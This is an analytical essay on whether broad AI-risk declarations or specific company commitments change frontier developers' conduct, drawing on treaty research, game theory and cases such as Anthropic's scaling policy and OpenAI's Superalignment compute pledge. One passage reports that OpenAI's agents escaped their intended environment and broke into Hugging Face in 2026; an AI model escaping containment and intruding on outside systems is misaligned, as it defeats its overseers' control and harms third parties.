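# Consensus statements and divisive commitments: which changes what AI developers do

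## The two kinds of text and what would count as an effect

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Since 2023, people who run these companies, and many who work for them, have signed public texts about the dangers of what they build. Some of these texts are broad declarations that almost anyone worried about AI could sign. Others are specific promises about a company's own conduct, which its rivals have often declined to match. Which kind is worth the effort depends largely on what developers did afterwards that they would not have done anyway.

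The best known of the declarations, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested the one-sentence form, and the center, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, released the text on 30 May 2023. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by then, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) featured three chief executives most prominently: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, and noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

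The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told Roose that they had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". In the preamble they gave two aims: to make it easier to voice worries about the most severe risks, and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. Neither aim requires a signer to do anything, so an executive could sign and then order a larger training run without contradicting the statement. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that this was a large part of the appeal, since the sentence avoided "any concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the release, similarly complained that the professors on the list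 could sign and change nothing.

Less than four months later, Anthropic (2023) published a different kind of text, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company sorted AI models into safety levels by how much catastrophic harm they could enable and set required safeguards for each level. It committed to pause training, delay release, or both whenever it lacked the safeguards its models required. An if-then commitment is a promise of this form, in which a model reaching a stated capability means that stated safeguards must be in place or work stops. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for severe risks, usually built from such commitments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a later text welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its own "unilaterally" and wanted every frontier developer to do the same.

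### Agreement and specificity

A consensus statement, such as the extinction sentence, is a declaration worded so that people who disagree about policy can all sign it, and it requires no identifiable act from them. A divisive commitment, such as Anthropic's pause promise, is a specific promise about the signer's own conduct that comparable actors refuse to make, usually because of the sacrifice it requires. A divisive demand, such as the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, is a specific call on others to act that many of them reject. Few people at the leading labs signed that letter.

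Agreement and specificity are separate properties, and all four combinations exist, so these texts can't be placed on a single scale from vague and popular to precise and contested. The extinction sentence is agreed and unspecific, while the pause promise was specific and disputed when Anthropic made it.

The voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 were both agreed and fairly specific. Wang, Huang and colleagues could score companies against a detailed rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but nobody could do that with the extinction sentence. Parts of the document are still vague. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the companies promised to release model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "only when intended" but did not say how a company should decide. They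 also did not say what they would do with the results of red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its faults. The seven rivals could agree partly because they had left the hardest choices open.

The remaining combination is a text that is disputed but unspecific. In July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter praising open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days afterwards. The letter split the field even though it committed its signers to no particular act, so controversy does not show that a text contains a specific commitment.

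Some texts fall near the boundary between the two kinds. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier developers, asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research, should that become necessary. Although the request has a specific addressee, it binds no signer, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found the language "notably careful and slightly vague", so it belongs with the consensus statements. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) admired the drafters for being less explicit in order to gain signatures. He quotes an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's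 security lapses to the public and the replacement of humanity to the signers. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was intentional and thought it was the right choice.

### Whose signature, and by what route

Nobody signed the extinction sentence on behalf of a company. The Center for AI Safety listed individuals with their job titles, after confirming each by email or personal contact. No leader at Meta signed, for example, but a longer copy of the list includes a research scientist at Meta AI. A chief executive can order a company to act on a conviction, within limits set by the board and investors, but signing a letter does not give that order. Employees can argue, refuse a task or leave, but they cannot bind the company.

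*Pacing the Frontier* drew all three sorts of support. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and hundreds of less senior people, and those who added comments wrote "in a personal capacity". OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. According to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn, signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though a much larger share of the most prominent people had signed. Headlines about what "AI workers" want are therefore based on a small and rather senior minority.

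A text could plausibly affect a developer's conduct in five ways. The most direct is by changing the signer's own policy. Anthropic put its pause promise into a company document alongside a protocol for testing models and a formal process for changing the rules. A consensus statement comes with neither, so any change it makes inside a signer's company has to come through people.

A consensus statement would most likely affect developers through their staff. Hendrycks described the 2023 statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. It went first to a few eminent researchers and then to the labs, where employees signed it. An engineer who learns that the chief executive and half the team share a worry can raise it with less risk to their career. The preamble calls this "common knowledge", meaning that people hold a view and each knows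 that the others know it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed in 2023, gave the same reason for signing again in 2026.

Customers can reward a company's promise or take their money elsewhere. Anthropic turned down an arrangement with the US Department of War, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take it up. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how staff at those two companies responded. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A divisive commitment at one company therefore led staff at its rivals to sign something close to a consensus statement, so the two kinds of text need not compete.

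A rival company may copy a commitment or exploit it. In September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A commitment can therefore stop being divisive within days. A writer in the online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* thought the 2023 policy was likely a "substantial catalyst" for the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced later, but also that Anthropic had oversold the policy, which the writer read as never strictly requiring a pause.

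The last route is through government, and it may be the main one for broad statements. The phrase "global priority" is aimed at public authorities more than at firms. Experts told Nolan that the 2026 request was a response to competition. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, they said, so the labs want an outside body that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. If they are right, a declaration that changes nothing at any signer's company could still matter a great deal by persuading a legislature to act.

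### Grading the evidence

People who say a text "worked" may mean anything from a speech echoing it to a developer halting a training run. Four grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest, distinguish these meanings.

1. Words repeated. Executives reuse the language, endorse the text or sign its successor. OpenAI's endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier* is evidence of this grade.
2. Internal policy changed. The company writes a new rule for itself, as Anthropic did in September 2023.
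3. Money or staff moved. The outside evaluators will count once they are at their desks; the announcement does not.
4. A costly act against the company's short-term interest, such as delaying a profitable model, losing a contract or stopping work while competitors continue.

The order follows from how hard each step is to fake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the older idea of a costly signal to AI. A costly signal is a statement or action that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they backed down. Senders can tie their hands by making a public commitment, or they can sink costs at the start. A consensus statement barely ties its signatories' hands, because almost nothing they did later would count as backing down. Outsiders could catch Anthropic breaking its promise, which makes the promise a better signal of intent, though breaking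 it may still turn out to hurt the company less than keeping it.

A high grade shows that something substantial happened, but not what caused it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, which is conduct of the fourth grade. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) traces the pause to an accident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same breach alarmed staff across the industry shortly before the letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. Someone who didn't know that the breach came before both the letter and the pause might think the letter caused the pause.

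### Why signers differ from non-signers

A subtler error comes from comparing companies that signed with companies that did not. Suppose there are ten developers, five cautious and five careless. The cautious ones test 80% of their new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the careless ones test 20%. A statement then circulates that changes nobody's behaviour. Four cautious developers and one careless one sign it. The signers test on average (4 × 80 + 20) / 5 = 68% of their models, and the non-signers (80 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 32%. The statement did not cause this 36-point gap. The gap is a selection effect, a difference between signers and non-signers that existed before signing and that observers mistake for a result of it.

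Following only the signers over time does not solve the problem. If signing has no effect but a looming law raises testing everywhere by ten points, signers go from 68% to 78% and non-signers from 32% to 42%. The signers' rise alone could be mistaken for an effect of signing, but subtracting the non-signers' rise from it correctly gives zero. This method still fails if the cautious companies were already improving faster than the rest, and with only a handful of frontier developers, there are few non-signers to compare with.

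Scholars of international law have debated the same point. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined an earlier study by Beth Simmons of one article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. She asked whether states comply because the commitment compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign, and argued that researchers must control for all sources of selection before they credit the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The constraining power of international treaties*, accepted that selection bias is real but replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. The effect may also differ between treaties. Lupu, in *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*, found that ratifying the UN convention on discrimination against women appears to have led to significant improvements in women's rights, while ratifying the convention against torture had no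 significant effect on torture.

Dates also mislead, because a signatory may already hold the position that a statement seems to have prompted. Altman signed the extinction sentence on or before 30 May 2023. Roose records that Altman had told the Senate earlier that month that AI should be regulated, and that a week before the statement he and two colleagues had proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any support for regulation that he voiced in June would therefore not show that signing had changed his position.

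Anthropic's policy presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. It appeared in September 2023, after Amodei had signed the extinction sentence, which may have influenced it, but Anthropic named other sources: a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals were developing, and policy proposals from Britain, the European Union and the United States. Many of the measures it adopted for its existing models repeated what it had promised the White House in July or was already doing. The company expected the "difficult, binding constraints" to be the stricter safeguards for more dangerous models it had not yet built. The policy's effect therefore can't be tested until those models exist and meeting the safeguards would delay the company or cost it money.

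## How the number of signers trades off against the strength of the demand

States may comply almost perfectly with their treaties only because they sign ones they were going to keep anyway. In the early 1990s, several treaty researchers concluded that enforcement matters little, because states usually keep their agreements although hardly anyone punishes a breach. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at fifteen local concerts and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may be making few mistakes because they have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

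Downs and colleagues therefore asked how deep each treaty was, meaning how far it required signers to depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II agreement made the United States and the Soviet Union cut their launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%, which matched what both were already planning. An AI company that pledges to run tests it already runs would have an equally good record of compliance.

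Deeper agreements also need more enforcement. In Downs and colleagues' model, two countries agree to lower their tariffs from 100%. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, each country can deter cheating by threatening to abandon it for two periods. But even a threat to abandon it permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

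Breadth is the share of the relevant actors who sign. Downs and colleagues suspected that deep agreements, which demand a lot of their members, are often small because leaving out reluctant states lets the rest set and enforce a higher standard. They wrote "We do not know" about whether states have to choose between breadth and depth.

### Six firms and one text

In an invented example, six AI firms can practise restraint at levels from 0 to 8, where a higher level means more testing, longer delays and fewer risky training runs. The highest levels they would accept are 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, and their current levels, in the same order, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 7. A proposed text requires level *d*, and every firm whose maximum is at least *d* signs and complies.

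| Level required (*d*) | Signers | Level × signers | Real change | Lowest level among all six afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the level demanded, *d*, by the number of signers favours a demanding text, with a peak of 12 at *d* = 6. But this product counts restraint that the firms were already practising. The real change is the sum, over the signers, of max(0, *d* − existing level). At *d* = 6, the real change is only 1, because the fifth firm moves from 5 to 6 and the sixth was already at 7. At *d* = 1, the two least careful firms each move from 0 to 1, so the undemanding text produces a larger real change of 2. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade agreements, similarly distinguishes what members agree to do on paper from how much they cooperate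 in practice.

If all six firms had started at 0, the two measures would be identical and the demanding text would score higher. The result also depends on how far the careful firms' current practice falls below their limits. In the table every firm is one step below its limit, so a text changes only the firms whose limit it exactly meets. If the fifth firm would accept 6 but currently practised only 2, the real change at *d* = 6 would be 4, twice that of the broad text. Anyone who prefers demanding commitments is therefore assuming that careful developers are doing much less than they would be willing to do. Anthropic's first policy gives mixed support for that assumption, since many of its measures for existing models were not new but its safeguards for future models were stricter.

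Adding up the changes also assumes that one firm's caution can make up for another's recklessness. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't work like that. Some depend only on the smallest contribution (weakest-link) and others only on the largest (best-shot). If any one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, safety is a weakest-link good, and only *d* = 1 raises the minimum. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. A safety technique that everybody can copy is closer to a best-shot good, and only *d* = 8 raises the maximum.

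*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out a race model by Armstrong and colleagues that fits neither rule. In the model, only the safety level of the firm that wins the race to transformative AI matters. If all six firms were equally likely to win, expected safety would equal their average safety level, and the ranking by real change would stand. But a firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. Careless firms' safety levels therefore count for more than their share of the six, which again favours a text those firms will sign.

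### Letting each firm promise something different

All these results assume a text that sets one level for everybody. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that this assumption produces the trade-off. Suppose eleven states vote on one pollution limit. If all eleven take part, the median state, the sixth greenest, decides the limit, but if only the five greenest take part, the third greenest decides it. Admitting reluctant states therefore weakens the limit for everyone. But if each state can have its own limit, a reluctant state gains nothing from letting greener states pollute more, so they have no reason to keep it out.

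In Gilligan's example of five countries, four emit 1 unit of pollution each without a treaty and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four cleaner countries lowers the total to about 3.5. If the dirtiest country joins, it cuts its own emissions by only a third, but the total falls to about 2.2, partly because three of the other four accept deeper cuts in return. Letting each firm sign at the highest level it can accept also helps in the six-firm example. All six firms move up one step, so the real change is 6, three times what the best uniform text achieved, and the minimum rises to 1.

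AI companies may not be able to get this result. The dirtiest country in Gilligan's example would be better off outside the treaty, where it would still enjoy the cleaner air produced by the others' efforts. It joins only because, in the model, nothing happens unless every invited state accepts, which Gilligan acknowledges is a limitation. A developer that stays out of a safety agreement similarly benefits from the lower risk, and may also win customers from its rivals. Thompson and Verdier also found, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, that tailored terms avoid giving every state the same inducement regardless of its costs, but require many more negotiations.

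Developers that write their own safety frameworks already set their own levels of commitment, although they did not bargain with one another over them. This makes it easier for more companies to take part, but it also lets a company choose a level it has already reached. Depth also has more than one dimension, a point that Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) stressed about treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* A framework might be specific about which tests to run but vague about what happens when a model fails them.

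Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off appears when a large group of states negotiates its first agreement, because their preferences differ so much, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If AI is similar, a shallow first text could still be followed by a deeper one.

### Promises that depend on other firms

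The limits in the six-firm example may not be fixed. A firm might refuse level 6 because the restraint itself is too burdensome, or because it would lose ground to rivals that refuse. In the second case, a conditional promise could persuade it. Suppose the third and fourth firms, which would accept only levels 2 and 3 on their own, would accept level 6 if four of the six firms did. The fifth and sixth firms accept it anyway, which brings the total to four. The third firm moves from 1 to 6, the fourth from 2 to 6 and the fifth from 5 to 6, so the real change is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. No uniform text without a condition achieved more than 2.

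The sixth firm does not change its own conduct, but its signature is indispensable because without it only three firms would be at level 6 and the condition would fail. If any one of the four withdraws, the condition lapses for the others that depend on it, and the real change drops to 1 at most. The two least careful firms remain at 0, so under a weakest-link rule the signers' restraint achieves nothing unless another text also binds those two firms to level 1.

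*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) works out a general version for countries. Each country passes a law stating the least it will do for any given effort by the others. A fixed rule then finds the highest set of actions that satisfies every law, and those actions become binding. In the paper's example, country A offers one gigatonne of carbon cuts for every two made worldwide, up to ten gigatonnes. Countries B, C and D each offer eight if the world total reaches 30. Together they would cut 10 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 34 gigatonnes, which is enough to trigger every offer in full, so all four countries are bound without signing a treaty.

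In theory, players who can talk beforehand should reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. In simulations of a simple test game, however, learning agents did better than they had without the mechanism but did not find the best equilibrium. Heitzig and colleagues also assumed full compliance. They noted that a country already acting without conditions has less left to offer. The same would be true of an AI company that restrained itself first and hoped to bargain later.

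In a June 2026 essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers could be shown to have done the same. This is weaker than the promise in the example because an expectation does not bind the company, and Anthropic did not say how many firms would be enough. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check the others. Requiring more firms makes a condition safer for the company that sets it but less likely to be met.

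An escape clause lets a company relax its commitment if, for example, rivals do not match it. The company restrains itself first and can stop if others do not follow, whereas a company that makes a conditional promise changes nothing until others join. An escape clause is more generous to rivals, but the company risks losing ground to them while it waits. Anthropic later gave competition as a reason for revising its policy.

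Checking compliance is expensive and may get harder with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier development. A country that stops alone lets its rival catch up, while stopping together benefits both, as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier in less time each month, and deterring it takes more monitoring. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries racing remains an equilibrium in the model, because neither would gain by stopping alone.

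Companies also face a legal obstacle. *Coordinated Pausing* considers several schemes for developers, including one in which a single auditor tests several companies' models and all the companies pause if any model fails. It names antitrust law as a particular difficulty. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, lists output restrictions among the antitrust concerns that cooperation between labs could raise, and an agreement among competitors to stop training looks much like an output restriction.

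### What a signature tells everyone else

The *d* = 1 text in the example requires the two least careful firms to do something, so it isn't a consensus statement. A text that requires no identifiable act is at *d* = 0, where all six firms sign and the real change is zero. If the extinction sentence had any effect, it must have come from what people learned from the signatures.

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and does not bind the sender. If half of all developers are careful, and 90% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones would sign such a statement, then a signer is careful with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, barely above the initial 50%. If only 40% of the careful developers and 5% of the careless ones would make a more demanding commitment, a developer that makes it is careful with probability 89%. The commitment is more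 informative because it is harder for careless developers to make than for careful ones. Refusing the undemanding statement is also more informative than signing it, since only a third of those who refuse are careful. Meta's absence from the 2023 list may therefore have been more informative than most of the names on it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026, argued that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, raised the cheap-talk objection. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise the episode was "just another bid for regulatory capture". An endorsement is even weaker evidence of commitment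 if the endorser might profit from it. Anthropic had called for the option of a pause that June, a week after filing confidentially to sell shares, and Fortune (2026) reported that some observers wondered whether the company was stirring up hype.

In an interview released on the same day as the endorsements, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale is expensive, which made this a costlier signal than an endorsement, though a company can have several reasons to delay. A commenter on *When AI Builds Itself*, a forum thread about Anthropic's June essay, wanted a signal that was harder to imitate. The commenter suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that anyone who paid Anthropic $100 billion should be able to sue if it breached or changed its scaling policy within five years.

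A statement can still matter when signing it requires no sacrifice, if firms are waiting for one another. Suppose the third and fourth firms can't make conditional promises and must decide at the same moment whether to go to level 6. Each gains 1 if both do it and loses 3 if it goes alone. If *p* is the chance that the other firm joins, a firm expects to gain from going ahead only when *p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3, so *p* must exceed 75%. If each firm puts the chance at 60%, both hold back, although both would prefer to go ahead together. A public statement that raises each estimate to 80% leads both to go ahead, even though their preferences are the same. A confidential survey would do less, because each firm also needs to know that the other has seen the result. A public list of names creates this common knowledge.

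Employees may benefit more than companies do, since colleagues have less reason to bluff one another. An early copy of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymous entries add to the total, but an engineer can't use them to find out which colleagues agree. They also suggest that some staff thought signing openly was risky, in which case a named signature would be some evidence of conviction.

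Among companies, the effect of a broad statement depends heavily on what each firm would do if its rivals stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes labs that may all be safer slowing down together, but that each risk defeat by slowing alone. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, however, a firm would keep racing even if all the others stopped. Every firm would still want its rivals to slow down, so all of them would endorse a joint slowdown and nobody would learn anything from the endorsements. If firms would rather stop once the others stop, they have an assurance problem instead, and a broad statement could be enough to get them moving. Anthropic's June statement implies that it has this preference, but a firm could say so without meaning it. A report OpenAI published the day before, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), argued that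 democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, which a firm with either preference could have written.

Formal models disagree about which situation the developers are in. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms the winner and the loser alike. A developer that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the same loss whether it races or stops, so it races however severe the catastrophe would be. In this model, a statement about extinction risk would change nothing, even if every signer meant it. But this result holds only while each developer expects the others to continue, and a credible joint commitment to stop would change that expectation.

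*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more hopeful model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research catches up. In the model, perpetual racing can be sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high. If that is right, a statement that convinced executives the danger was high could change their conduct without binding them to anything. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a firm can't respond to an advance it can't see. Agreement about the danger doesn't solve that problem, but giving outside evaluators access to the company might. Amodei presents this as a step that one company can take alone, before any rival has agreed to slow down.

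## What leaders and companies did after signing broad statements

In January 2017, six years before the extinction statement, AI researchers and executives met at Asilomar in California to look for principles they could all accept. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the meeting. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI, tried to distil it into a shared set of principles, and kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported.

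### Asilomar and the clause on racing

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 clauses and more than 5,700 signatures. The fifth clause reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The signatories include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Elon Musk, who then co-chaired OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook. The clause names no standard and no way to check whether teams comply. Susan Craw, an AI professor quoted in Conn's *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017), thought the clause would be hard to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle".

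Some of what the signers' companies did next matched the clause. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were direct rivals, published a joint paper on training AI systems from human preferences. But researchers from Google and OpenAI had already written a paper on AI safety together in June 2016, before the Asilomar meeting. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 went further than the clause, changing internal policy and making a much more specific promise than anything in the principles. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) before OpenAI did. The charter and the principles share a theme and some people, which is weak evidence that one led to the other.

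Two months before the charter, Musk wanted OpenAI to move faster toward AGI, according to testimony in the spring 2026 trial of his lawsuit accusing the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described a staff meeting in February 2018 where Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared that another company would get there first and might misuse it (The American Bazaar, 2026). Achiam objected to the rushed timeline, and Musk called him a "jackass", according to *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026). Musk denied the insult but conceded that he might have said "don't be a jackass" in a friendly way (Lopatto, 2026). Achiam works for the company Musk was suing, so his account isn't neutral. His colleagues evidently took his side at the time, since Dario Amodei,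 then at OpenAI, presented him with a trophy at the next meeting.

Conn quotes Musk as saying in 2017 that companies "kind of have to race" or their competitors will crush them. In the same article, the psychologist Joshua Greene argued that the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that you will get a disproportionate share of the benefits. Achiam's testimony suggests another reason, fear of what a rival would do with the technology. Someone with that fear could sign the fifth clause in good faith and push for speed a year later. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified that in the company's early years there were "a lot of discussions" about how not to start an arms race, California Insider reports. The principles gave those discussions a shared aim but included no way to decide when one company should hold back.

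Within about two and a half years of Asilomar, OpenAI had promised to step aside for a safer rival but had also raised money to compete with one. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Altman told the court in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

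### The Rome Call and a week in June 2020

On 28 February 2020 senior executives of Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on their companies' behalf. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life organised it, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government also signed. The Call sets out six principles for AI: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. As with the Asilomar text, signers decide for themselves what each principle requires.

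Less than four months after signing the Rome Call, IBM and Microsoft both gave up sales in ways that fitted it well. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use. In the same week Amazon, which had not signed, barred the police from using its facial recognition for a year. All three companies were responding to the protests about policing that followed the killing of George Floyd that May. Since Amazon acted similarly without signing, there is little reason to credit the Rome Call with IBM's and Microsoft's decisions.

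Microsoft's later record is mixed. It published a detailed internal standard for responsible AI in June 2022. In early 2023, while adding OpenAI's models to its products, it cut the team that had worked with designers on ethics but kept the office that writes its responsible AI rules.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic after May 2023

Senior leaders other than the chief executives also signed the extinction statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's list, OpenAI's signers included Sutskever, then chief scientist, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Google DeepMind's included its co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed, as did her brother Dario. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed, but its chief executive,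 Satya Nadella, did not.

All three of the leading developers soon did things that someone worried about extinction would want. OpenAI announced a new alignment team in July 2023 and published a safety framework that December. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with a framework in May 2024. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.)

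The same companies also kept building more capable models as fast as they could. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI of gaps between what AI companies say and do, includes the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. ControlAI says Anthropic had committed not to advance the state of the art, yet Anthropic promoted the model as one that "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The list also covers lobbying against AI rules by companies whose leaders had signed. However, building a better model does not contradict the extinction statement, and many at these companies believed that careful developers had to stay at the frontier to have any influence on it. A company's conduct would clearly conflict with the statement if, for example, it withdrew resources from work on the risk itself, as OpenAI did in one well-documented case.

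### The promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the statement appeared, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a team called Superalignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that AI far smarter than people could lead to human extinction and that nobody knew how to control it. They gave themselves four years to solve the problem, and OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to it. Compute is computing power, which mostly means specialised chips. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike tweeted that 20% "is not a small amount" and that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. Part of the programme was therefore already running, and five weeks is a short time to plan and budget for such a programme,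 so the planning had probably begun before the statement came out.

No rival matched OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, so it belongs with the divisive commitments, even though the people who made it had just signed a consensus statement. The promise was also less precise than it looked. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The first reading would give the team four times as much computing power as the second. The promise also covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity doubled every year after that, 5% of the original amount would be 5% of its capacity in the first year, 2.5% in the second and about 0.6% in the fourth.

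However the commitment is interpreted, the team said it got too little computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller share in OpenAI's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said Murati was among those involved in the decisions. She and Sutskever had signed the extinction statement, so signers were on both sides of the dispute.

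Most of the sources thought the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman and staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. But one source said the trouble began when the team was formed. The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

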